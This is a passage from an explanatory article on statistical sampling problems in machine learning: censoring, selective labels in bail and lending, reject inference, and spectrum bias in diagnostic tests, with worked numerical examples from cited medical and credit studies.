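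Both corrections require following each spell to its end. On the day of the snapshot, an analyst knows only how long each spell has lasted so far. Spells are on average half over by then, so the average time so far is 5.6 months. This is fairly close to the true mean of 6.5 months only because two errors partly cancel. The snapshot contains too many long spells, which raises the average, and the analyst has measured only the first part of each spell, which lowers it.

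Cancer screening has the same problem. A slow-growing tumour may be detectable for years before it causes symptoms, while a fast-growing one can appear and make the patient ill between two scans. Screening therefore finds a disproportionate share of slow-growing tumours, and a model trained on these cases may predict outcomes that are too favourable for tumours that doctors find in other ways.

### Outcomes after recording stops

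A case is censored if its outcome had not occurred when observation stopped. Unlike a truncated case, it has a record, so the developer has to decide how to handle it.

Suppose a company wants to predict which customers will cancel within 12 months of joining. Each month, 5 percent of the remaining customers cancel, so the true 12-month rate is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. The company has records for 2,000 customers. Half joined more than a year ago, and 460 of them cancelled within 12 months: 265 in the first six months and 195 in the next six. The other half joined six months ago. Of these, 265 have cancelled, and the 12-month outcome for the other 735 is unknown because they are still customers.

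| What the company does | Calculation | Estimated 12-month rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the 735 undecided customers as loyal | 725 / 2,000 | 36% |
| Deletes the 735 but keeps recent customers who cancelled | 725 / 1,265 | 57% |
| Deletes everyone who joined six months ago | 460 / 1,000 | 46% |

Deleting the undecided customers removes only people who have not cancelled, so it is the same error as deleting incomplete records whose outcomes differ from the rest. Deleting all recent customers avoids this error because the rule depends on when people joined rather than whether they cancelled, but it discards half the data.

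Either mistake can distort a predictive model more than it distorts the average. Suppose all the recent customers joined through a new app. If the company labels the undecided ones as loyal, a model will learn that only 26 percent of app customers cancel within a year. If the company deletes them, the only app customers left in the data are those who cancelled, and the model will learn that all app customers cancel within a year.

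Medical studies have the same problem when patients move away or stop attending. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* gives this loss to follow-up as an example of selection. It cites a review in which 89 of 152 prediction studies either did not handle censoring or gave no information about it.

### How survival methods use unfinished cases

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Its standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, uses each case for as long as someone observed it. The method divides time into short intervals and estimates the share of cases that have not had the event by time t as

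S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each interval up to t. Here n₁ is the number of cases still under observation and without the event at the start of the first interval, and d₁ is the number that have the event during it.

In the example, two six-month intervals are enough. All 2,000 customers contribute to the first, in which 530 cancel and 1,470 (73.5 percent) stay. Only the older customers contribute to the second. Of the 735 still subscribed when it starts, 195 cancel and 540 (again 73.5 percent) stay. Multiplying 0.735 by 0.735 gives 54 percent still subscribed after a year, so the estimated cancellation rate is 46 percent.

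Kaplan-Meier gives a rate for a group, but a developer who wants to train an ordinary classifier can use inverse-probability-of-censoring weights. The developer keeps only customers whose 12-month outcome is known and weights each by one divided by the probability that such an outcome would be known by now. The company has seen every cancellation in the first six months after joining, so those 530 customers get a weight of 1. It could have seen a later cancellation, or a full year without one, only in the half who joined more than a year ago, so the 195 later cancellations and the 540 customers who stayed get a weight of 2. The weighted data contain 530 + 390 = 920 cancellations among 2,000 customers, or 46 percent.

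Both methods assume that censoring is unrelated to the outcome, at least among cases with the same inputs. Here, that means recent customers will go on to behave as older ones did. Suppose recent customers got a six-month discount, and 10 percent of those remaining will cancel each month once it ends. Then 61 percent of them will cancel within a year, and the true rate for all 2,000 customers is 53 percent, but both methods still give 46 percent. Adding discount status as an input would not help, because there is a lack of overlap in time, with nobody who got the discount having been a customer for more than six months.

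Censoring can also depend on the outcome more directly. If patients stop coming to a clinic because they are too ill to travel, those who keep coming are healthier, and Kaplan-Meier will overestimate survival. In a study of heart attacks, deaths from other causes must be handled separately, because a patient who dies in a road accident cannot later have a heart attack. An analyst who treats such deaths as ordinary censoring will overestimate how many patients have one.

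Doctors' decisions can cause this kind of censoring too. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from an unconscious patient because they expect a poor recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. Methods such as matched comparisons and sensitivity analyses can clarify the resulting bias but cannot supply the missing outcomes (*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, 2026). If a developer labels all these deaths as poor recoveries, the model may learn to predict which patients doctors withdraw life support from. Asking experts what would have happened avoids that label but relies on the same kind of judgement that led to the withdrawal.

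### Outcomes recorded only after a decision

Waiting longer would reveal whether the undecided customers cancel, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan or whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come back to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave this situation its name in machine learning. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

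The problem is common. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, had demographic information on every applicant but information on candidate quality only for those the firm interviewed. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem since at least the 1980s under the name verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from electrocardiograms. Doctors use both the electrocardiogram and other clinical information to decide whom to test.

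A model trained on such outcomes estimates something different from what its developer intended. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model estimates how likely an outcome is for people about whom a human decision-maker had already made a particular prediction. In a court, those are the people a judge thought safe to release.

Missing outcomes for detained defendants do no harm if the release decision depended only on inputs that the model also has, and if every kind of defendant had some chance of release. But judges see things that are not in the file. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. Half have a stable home, and 10 percent of them would reoffend if released. The other half do not, and 50 percent of them would. The judge learns about their homes in court and releases only the first half. Ten of the 100 released defendants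 reoffend, so a model trained only on the records will give all 200 a risk of 10 percent, when the true average is 30 percent. If a court released everyone on the model's advice, 60 people would reoffend instead of the expected 20.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, for certain measures of error, the data can narrow an algorithm's performance only to a range if the decision-maker had information that the data lack. Narrowing it to a single value requires assuming that selection depended only on recorded inputs and that there was overlap, meaning that cases with any given inputs had some chance of being selected. The law can rule out overlap. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the data may contain no outcomes for any of them.

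### Using differences between judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing any missing outcomes. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict one releases 80. The researcher takes the 90 whom the lenient judge released, has the model pick the 10 with the highest predicted risk, and treats those 10 as jailed. The outcomes of the other 80 are all on record. If 11 of them failed to return to court, compared with 15 of the 80 whom the strict judge released, the model did better at the same release rate.

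The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar defendants, for example because the court assigns cases at random. Even then, contraction can test only a model that is stricter than the most lenient judge, not one that would release people whom no judge released.

Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied related methods to New York City bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency. In one simulation, an algorithm's decisions cut crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 percent without changing the share of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The researchers had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so these figures depend on more assumptions than the results of a contraction test do.

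### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a bad risk. Hard cut-off augmentation scores rejected applicants with a model trained on accepted ones, and labels them as bad if their predicted risk is above a threshold. Parcelling divides rejected applicants into bands by score, assumes a default rate for each band, and randomly labels applicants as bad at that rate. Analysts usually assume a higher rate than the one among accepted applicants in the same band.

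Researchers rarely learn whether these guesses are right, because most can test them only on accepted applicants. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had better data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain: 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones, and 1,967 approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Bad loans made up 39 percent of the accepted group and 66 percent of the group approved at random.

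Monedo had historically accepted between 20 and 40 percent of applications. If the random sample represents all applicants, these figures imply that between 73 and 84 percent of rejected applicants would have been bad. Labelling them all as bad would therefore mislabel roughly a sixth to a quarter of them.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with each method and tested them on the random sample. The table's last column shows the share of bad loans among the applicants a lender would approve using each model, averaged over approval rates from 20 to 40 percent.

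| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, sets aside the rejected applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable. It also sets aside those most like the accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged dataset. Compared with ignoring rejected applicants, this method resulted in about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 approved. Setting applicants aside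 instead of guessing their outcomes contributed more to this improvement than any other step.

Correcting the test set made a larger difference than correcting the training data. When the researchers tested models only on accepted applicants, the AUROC estimates were typically off by 0.12. They then added rejected applicants to the test set and drew each one's label at random, using the probability of default from an earlier scoring model. Averaging the AUROC over many draws, this method cut the typical error to 0.01. They estimate that a lender using it to set its approval rate would earn about 8 percent more profit.

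These results come from a lender whose approvals were fully automatic, so the data probably contained nearly everything that influenced its decisions. At other lenders, staff may overrule a score, for example because they know of a court judgment against the applicant. When Kozodoi and colleagues simulated such overrides, their test estimates became less accurate but were still much better than estimates from accepted applicants alone. When the simulated overrides affected more than 20 percent of decisions, their training method did worse than a type of model introduced by the economist James Heckman, which estimates acceptance and default together. On Monedo's real data, a version of this type of model had barely improved on ignoring rejected applicants.

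### When the data cannot support the correction

Correcting for what lenders knew but did not record usually requires a shadow variable, a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but does not affect acceptance once repayment and the other characteristics are taken into account. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study, co-written by Bücker, that used a shadow variable to analyse a German bank's records. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default.

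The 2013 study chose the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address because it had almost no effect on acceptance. Bücker found that it was also almost unrelated to default, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 10 is a common minimum for a useful variable. The correction also gave a few applicants such large weights that the 4,000 accepted applications carried only about as much information as 154 equally weighted ones.

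None of the other 12 characteristics in the bank's data would have worked as a shadow variable. Those with no clear effect on acceptance were weak predictors of default. The only strong predictor, the credit bureau score, was also one of the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender. A lender trying to avoid defaults will use any characteristic that predicts them, so even a larger dataset from the same lender will not contain a good shadow variable.

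The credit scores of Lending Club's funded and declined applicants also overlap only partly. The lowest score among its funded loans from 2014 was 662, and 66 percent of the applications it declined had lower scores. Any estimate of how those applicants would have repaid is an extrapolation from people with higher scores. *Hidden Tails* (2026) concludes that selectively recorded outcomes are compatible with a range of values for the whole population's risk of extreme losses, and calculates that range instead of a single figure.

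Retraining on each new batch of accepted applicants can hide the problem. In a toy example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on their outcomes pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data never include outcomes for rejected applicants that could contradict the model. Bücker cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of true cases it finds, falls sharply.

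### Approving a small random share

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and approves the 3,000 with the best scores, of whom 300 default. It also approves a random 2 percent of the other 7,000, or 140 people, of whom 56 default. Each of the 140 represents 50 applicants, so the estimated number of defaults among all 10,000 is 300 + 56 × 50 = 3,100, or 31 percent, compared with 10 percent among the 3,000 approved by score.

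Random approval works even if staff had private reasons for rejecting people, because those reasons don't affect the draw. The lender also knows each person's chance of selection and doesn't have to estimate it. But with only 140 people, the estimated default rate of 40 percent among applicants who would otherwise have been rejected has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the 10 percent figure is wrong, but the sample is too small to train a detailed model of which of these applicants would repay.

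The cost depends on the size of the loans. If each of the 56 defaulters had borrowed $375, the average loan that Kozodoi and colleagues assumed in their profit calculations, the lender would lose at most $21,000 of principal. A mortgage lender would lose far more. Borrowers who default can also end up worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a cheaper version in which the lender occasionally approves applicants below the usual cut-off, but none below a second, lower limit. This limit reduces losses, but the lender still learns nothing about applicants below it. The paper also shows in a mathematical model that a lender who never approves applicants below the cut-off can settle on one that is too high and approve too few people from minority groups.

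Courts cannot reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to improve a dataset, so researchers rely on differences between judges. Hospitals, however, can offer the definitive test to a random sample of patients whom doctors would not otherwise test, if the test is safe enough to give to people who probably don't need it.

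## Spectrum bias: how the mix of cases changes accuracy

Even a dataset with complete records and correct outcomes can give a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy. Some cases are easier to classify than others, so measured accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in the test. A cancer test will do better on healthy volunteers and patients with large tumours than on people who come to a clinic with a vague pain. Doctors noticed this problem in diagnostic tests decades before developers began training neural networks on medical images, and most evidence about its size comes from medicine.

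### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and a test flags 80 of them along with 90 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 80 percent and its specificity is 90 percent. Of the 170 people it flags, 80 have the infection, so the positive predictive value is 47 percent. Of the 830 it clears, 810 don't have the infection, so the negative predictive value is 98 percent.

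Predictive values depend directly on the base rate. If only 10 of 1,000 patients had the infection, the same test would flag 8 of them and 99 of the others, and a positive result would be right only 7 percent of the time.

Doctors can adjust for the base rate with likelihood ratios:

positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

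Multiplying a patient's odds of disease before the test by one of these ratios gives the odds after a positive or negative result. In the first example, the odds before the test are 100 to 900, or 0.111, and the positive likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds after a positive result are therefore 0.889, which is again a probability of 47 percent. Dividing the positive ratio by the negative one gives the diagnostic odds ratio, which summarizes how well the test separates the two groups. It is 36 in this example and would be 1 for a useless test.

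All of these measures require a threshold that separates positive from negative results. Many models produce a score instead, and developers usually summarise how well it ranks cases with the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A change in the base rate alone does not affect sensitivity, specificity or AUROC. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so doubling their number doesn't change it if they are the same kinds of people as before. Doctors often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test for this reason, but a hospital with more cases of a disease than a family practice usually has different kinds of cases too.

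### Two tests that disappointed doctors

In 1978, the American physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests look promising at first but turn out to have little value. One of their two examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that researchers had hoped would reveal bowel cancer. The other was the nitroblue tetrazolium test, which stains white blood cells and was supposed to distinguish bacterial infections from other illnesses.

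The bowel cancer test had done well in patients with advanced disease. Later studies found that many people with small tumours had normal levels of the protein, while smokers and people with liver disease often had high ones. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study should include mild and severe cases, and that its participants without the disease should include people with illnesses easily confused with it. They also criticised studies in which the person interpreting the test already knew the diagnosis.

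### Why errors cluster near the threshold

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the mix of patients affects accuracy. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. Any measurement has error, and an error changes the diagnosis only if it moves the reading across the threshold. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone whose true level is 7.2 will get a reading below 7.0 about 34 percent of the time. For someone whose true level is 9.0, this will happen about once in 30,000 tests.

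A test's overall sensitivity is therefore an average over different kinds of patient:

sensitivity = Σ (share of cases of each kind) × (sensitivity for that kind)

Suppose a test catches 95 percent of severe cases and 60 percent of mild ones. In a study where 90 percent of the cases are severe, its sensitivity will be 91.5 percent. In a clinic where 30 percent of the cases are severe, the same test will have a sensitivity of 70.5 percent.

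Specificity varies in the same way. Doctors use a protein called B-type natriuretic peptide to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure can also raise it. If a test is negative for 98 percent of healthy people and 80 percent of people with a similar disease, its specificity will be 98 percent in a study with only healthy controls. In a clinic where half of the non-cases have the similar disease, its specificity will be 89 percent.

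AUROC also changes with the mix, because it is an average over pairs of cases and non-cases. Suppose a model scores a severe case above a healthy person 99 percent of the time, but a mild case above a person with a similar disease only 60 percent of the time. It scores a severe case above a person with the similar disease, and a mild case above a healthy person, 85 percent of the time. A test set of severe cases and healthy people gives an AUROC of 0.99. If half of the cases are mild and half of the non-cases have the similar disease, the AUROC is 0.82.

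Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two ways populations can differ. In the first, they moved everyone's true values up or down together, much as patients' values might differ between a hospital and a family practice. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, because more of the remaining cases were just above the threshold and more of the non-cases were far below it. The likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

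The second simulation used a population with two groups, one well above the threshold and one well below it. When 20 percent of people had the disease, the test's sensitivity was 98 percent and its specificity 99 percent, compared with 85 and 95 percent at the same base rate in the first simulation. The test was more accurate because fewer people were close to the threshold. Researchers can create a similar gap between groups by recruiting patients from a hospital and controls from the community.

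### What this does to a positive result

Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. About 10 percent of these patients have a bacterial infection. One published study of the test compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Another study tested people in the general population. The table applies both sets of results to 1,000 of the doctor's patients.

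| | Hospital patients and orthopaedic controls | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Infected patients flagged, out of 100 | 97 | 72 |
| Uninfected patients flagged, out of 900 | 27 | 72 |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 50% |

A doctor who relied on the first study would expect about one in five positive results to be wrong, but half would be. Many patients would get antibiotics they didn't need. Adjusting for the base rate does not prevent this mistake, because both columns already use the correct base rate of 10 percent. The error comes from using a sensitivity and specificity measured on easier cases.

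### How large the effect is in practice

The diagnostic odds ratio is about 1,045 in the first column of the table and 30 in the second, a 35-fold difference. Real studies show a smaller difference on average. A 1999 paper by Lijmer compared 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that recruited patients with a disease and a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of the same test in ordinary clinical patients.

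If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, its diagnostic odds ratio is 16. A ratio of 3.0 would triple that to 48, making the test appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 87 percent. At a base rate of 10 percent, its positive predictive value would appear to be 43 percent instead of 31 percent.

There is little evidence on the most extreme designs, which compare severe cases with healthy controls. Rutjes (2004), in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy*, reviewed the research and found only limited evidence about distorted selection of participants. A later analysis of 487 studies included only five with this extreme design, covering two tests. Their diagnostic odds ratios were 4.9 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data were also compatible with no effect. The overestimate was severe for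 a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

Selecting patients can also make a test look worse. In the same analysis, studies that included only people whose doctors had referred them for the test had odds ratios half as high as those in studies that admitted people by their symptoms. This is probably because doctors skip the test when the diagnosis is obvious and refer the doubtful cases.

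Sometimes the design makes little difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies of an automated test for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in spinal tissue. Four of the studies used separate control groups. Leaving them out changed the estimated sensitivity from 77 to 80 percent and specificity from 100 to 99 percent. With five studies left, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59 to 92 percent, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

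The mechanism Usher-Smith and colleagues describe may explain why specificity hardly changed. A patient whose back pain has another cause normally has no tuberculosis DNA in the spine, so few patients without the disease come close to testing positive. The choice of reference standard, the method that decides who truly has the disease, affected specificity far more. Ye and colleagues estimated specificity at 62 percent from studies that relied on bacterial culture alone. Culture misses many spinal infections, and these studies counted them as false positives when the DNA test detected them.

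### "Spectrum bias" or "spectrum effect"

In 2002, Mulherin and Miller questioned whether "bias" was the right word for differences in accuracy between groups of patients. They preferred "spectrum effect", as do Usher-Smith and colleagues, on the grounds that such variation is normal and does not mean a study's design is poor.

In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) studied people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. The same two pathologists used the same procedure in both groups to look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* under a microscope. A DNA test served as the reference standard. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese (96 percent) but only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66 percent).

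The likely reason is that the Mozambicans' infections were lighter. Among people who tested positive by both methods, 21 percent of Mozambicans and 5 percent of Portuguese had only mild colonisation. The base rates were similar, since the DNA test found the infection in 93 percent of the Mozambicans and 98 percent of the Portuguese. But a survey that used only the microscope would have put the rates at 64 and 95 percent, making the infection look much rarer in Mozambique than it was.

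Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call it a spectrum effect when a test's sensitivity or specificity varies between groups, and a spectrum bias when its likelihood ratios vary as well. In the second case, a doctor who uses the overall ratio will misjudge a patient's risk. Their example is the smear test for cervical cancer and its precursors in 1,781 French women. At routine screening, the test had a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 94 percent. Among women whom doctors had referred to a clinic after an abnormal result, sensitivity was 93 percent and specificity was 60 percent.

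The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 at screening and 2.3 in the clinics. About 5 percent of the screened women had the disease, so a screened woman with a positive smear had about a 41 percent chance of having it. A doctor who used the clinics' ratio would have estimated that chance at 12 percent.

Part of this difference came from the people reading the smears. When other pathologists read them without knowing the women's histories, the gap in specificity shrank from 34 points to 15. Pathologists who know that a woman has had an abnormal result may be more inclined to see another. So a comparison between settings can mix the effect of different patients with the effect of readers' expectations.

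Elie and Coste's distinction is less clear-cut than it seems. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so any change in sensitivity or specificity must change at least one of the ratios. Suppose a test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent in one group, but 72 and 92 percent in another. The positive likelihood ratio is 9 in both groups, but the negative ratio is 0.11 in the first and 0.30 in the second. Elie and Coste use a significance test to decide whether the ratios vary, so a small study can miss a real change.

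It is simpler to use "effect" for the variation between patients and "bias" for the error of measuring accuracy on one mix and applying it to another. The Portuguese figure of 96 percent is correct for the people in that study and becomes biased only if someone applies it to Mozambique.

### Learned models have two ways to go wrong

A test set made up mostly of easy cases, such as very sick patients and healthy people, makes any machine learning model look more accurate than it is. A more representative test set corrects this. Training on easy cases can also make the model itself worse, because the features that separate very sick people from healthy ones may not separate mild cases from people with similar diseases. Correcting that requires new training data. A blood test doesn't have this training problem, because it works the same way whoever takes part in its evaluation.

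Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides a clear example. In 2021, researchers in Heidelberg, Germany, trained a neural network to recognise it from images of the skin. Their camera records 100 narrow bands of light, which carry information about blood flow and oxygen. The model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in distinguishing patients with sepsis from healthy volunteers and people having pancreatic surgery. The team suspected the comparison was too easy and never submitted the work for peer review.

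For *AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction* (Seidlitz, Hölzl and colleagues, 2025), the team next photographed the hands of every adult admitted to a surgical intensive care unit over about 14 months. Doctors there have to tell patients with sepsis from others who are also critically ill. The team tested the old model on the new patients and trained another with the same machine learning method.

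| People in the training data | People in the test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patients, healthy volunteers and surgical patients | The same groups | 0.91 |
| Sepsis patients, healthy volunteers and surgical patients | Intensive care patients | 0.73 |
| Intensive care patients | Intensive care patients | 0.80 |

The old model's AUROC fell by 0.18. Training on intensive care patients recovered 0.07, which is a rough estimate of the harm from unsuitable training data. The other 0.11 reflects how much harder the task is in intensive care, which the original test set did not show.

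This split is only approximate, because the datasets differed in more than severity of illness. In the 2021 data, people with and without sepsis also differed in age, other illnesses and treatment, and the hardware and imaging procedure varied. The old model may have learned to recognise older skin or the effects of a drug.

Even the figure of 0.80 may be somewhat high. Seidlitz and colleagues left 71 of the 508 intensive care patients out of this analysis because experts could not decide whether those patients had sepsis. They were probably among the hardest to classify. All the patients also came from one hospital, where most of the sepsis cases had started with an infection in the abdomen.

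### Models that learn the wrong distinction

If cases and non-cases come from different sources, a model can score well by learning to tell the sources apart. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, cite a review that found that none of 62 studies applying machine learning to COVID-19 had produced a model with potential for clinical use. Some developers of chest X-ray models took their COVID-19 images from adults and their other images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged one to five.

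Suppose a developer trains a model on chest images from 1,000 adults with COVID-19 and 1,000 young children without it. The model can classify every image correctly by recognising an adult's chest. It will also score perfectly on a test set drawn at random from the same 2,000 images. In an emergency department for adults, the model will flag every patient, with a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero. The two training groups do not overlap in age, so the data include no adults without COVID-19.

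Traces of treatment can cause the same problem. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that some X-rays of a collapsed lung show the tube used to treat it. A model that learns to find the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. In the Heidelberg study, adding the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, increased the sepsis model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87. Seidlitz and colleagues warn that doses depend on treatment guidelines, which differ between health systems and change over time, so the improvement may not carry over to other hospitals.

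Some studies test models on a less useful comparison than the one doctors need. Doctors can usually tell a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease from a healthy person without software. It would help them more to predict which people with mild memory problems will get worse. Varoquaux and Cheplygina collected results from 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's and its early stages from brain scans, and found that larger datasets had not made models better at this prediction. Studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. Varoquaux and Cheplygina think the larger studies were closer to real clinical conditions, though small studies also give more variable results, and researchers may be more likely to publish those that show high accuracy.

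### A different mix of tumours and tissue

The data a model is used on can also contain the same kinds of case as its training data, but in different proportions. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) tested a model that looks for breast cancer cells in microscope slides of lymph nodes. The model was trained on CAMELYON, a public collection of slides from five Dutch hospitals. Its AUROC for distinguishing slides with and without cancer was 0.969 on a CAMELYON test set and 0.929 on slides from a hospital in Linköping, Sweden.

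Lobular cancer, a less common type whose cells look different, made up about 12 percent of the slides in the CAMELYON test set and 33 percent of those from Linköping. When the researchers removed these slides from both sets, the drop disappeared, and the model did slightly better in Linköping (0.992) than on CAMELYON (0.976). This suggests that the model was already weak on lobular cancer, but the CAMELYON test set had too few lobular slides to lower its score much.

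Suppose a model finds 95 percent of common tumours and 70 percent of lobular ones. Its overall sensitivity will be 92 percent when 12 percent of tumours are lobular and 87 percent when 33 percent are. If the developer reports sensitivity separately for each type, a hospital can calculate the overall sensitivity to expect for its own mix of cases.

Changing the type of operation caused a larger problem. All of the training slides showed sentinel nodes, the first lymph nodes that a tumour drains into. Surgeons remove these to check whether the cancer has spread, and if it has, they may operate again to remove more nodes from the armpit. Jarkman and colleagues tested the model on nodes from this second operation. They scored it on how many separate areas of cancer it found at several permitted rates of false alarms. The score fell from 0.838 on CAMELYON to 0.503 on these nodes, and excluding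 lobular cancers raised it only to 0.594.

On 259 slides without cancer, the model raised 9,088 false alarms, about 35 per slide. It often mistook dead fat and reactions to foreign material for tumours. Both are common in tissue that has already been operated on, so they are likely to be rare in sentinel nodes. After the researchers retrained the model with local slides of both kinds, it raised 327 false alarms on the same slides, or 1.3 per slide.

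The local test sets had only 68 slides in total, and only one of the original model's drops in performance was statistically significant, the drop in finding separate areas of cancer in the second kind of operation. The researchers had left out slides that contained only isolated tumour cells, the smallest deposits, because the model had not learned to detect them. Its accuracy on the full range of slides a pathologist sees would probably be lower.

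### Base rate or spectrum?

A model may fail in a new place because the base rate is different, the mix of cases is different, or both. In *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses nine facts, such as smoking and self-rated health, to estimate whether a woman past menopause has chronic lung disease. They trained it on 4,578 women in an American survey and tested it on other women from that survey, participants in an English survey, and 650 patients of a gynaecology department in a Chinese hospital.

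| | American training data | English survey | Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with lung disease | 9.8% | 6.8% | 17.1% |
| AUROC | 0.771 | 0.762 | 0.693 |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Specificity | 72% | 73% | 88% |

The model missed 70 of the 111 Chinese patients with lung disease. At the threshold Du and colleagues chose, sending every patient for a lung examination would have been better than using the model. They attribute the failure to spectrum bias caused by differences between community and hospital patients.

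The higher base rate in the hospital explains part of the failure. The Chinese patients had 2.76 times as many cases of lung disease as the model predicted, so its average prediction was about 6.2 percent. If only the base rate had differed, the average prediction would have been at least 9.8 percent, the American rate, because a group with more cases has more women with high-risk answers. There would then have been at most 1.74 times as many cases as predicted. The rest of the gap arose because the model gave the Chinese patients lower risks than the Americans, although the Chinese patients were more likely to be ill.

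Smoking probably accounts for much of this. It was the strongest predictor in the model, but 85 percent of the Chinese patients had never smoked, compared with 52 percent of the American women. Du and colleagues had no information on other causes of lung disease, such as air pollution and smoke from cooking fires. A difference in smoking rates alone would be covariate shift and would not make the predictions too low, but women in the Chinese hospital also had a higher risk than American women who gave the same answers.

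A change in the base rate alone would have left AUROC, sensitivity and specificity unchanged, apart from chance. All three differed, which also suggests another cause. Tests usually have higher sensitivity and lower specificity in hospital patients, but this model had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in them. The hospital patients' disease may have been more severe, but the model uses indirect signs rather than measurements of the lungs, and the most important sign was rare in this group.

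The data cannot show how much of the remaining difference comes from the hospital and how much from the country. The good result in England suggests that the model can work in another country when the people also come from a general survey. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need results from a community survey in China or a hospital in the United States.

The two problems need different repairs. If only the base rate differs, a developer can multiply everyone's odds by a constant, as with a model trained on deliberately over-sampled patients. Raising the Chinese patients' predictions this way would correct the average risk and bring more of them above the threshold, but the AUROC would still be 0.693. Improving the AUROC would take new training data or new inputs, such as exposure to smoke at home.

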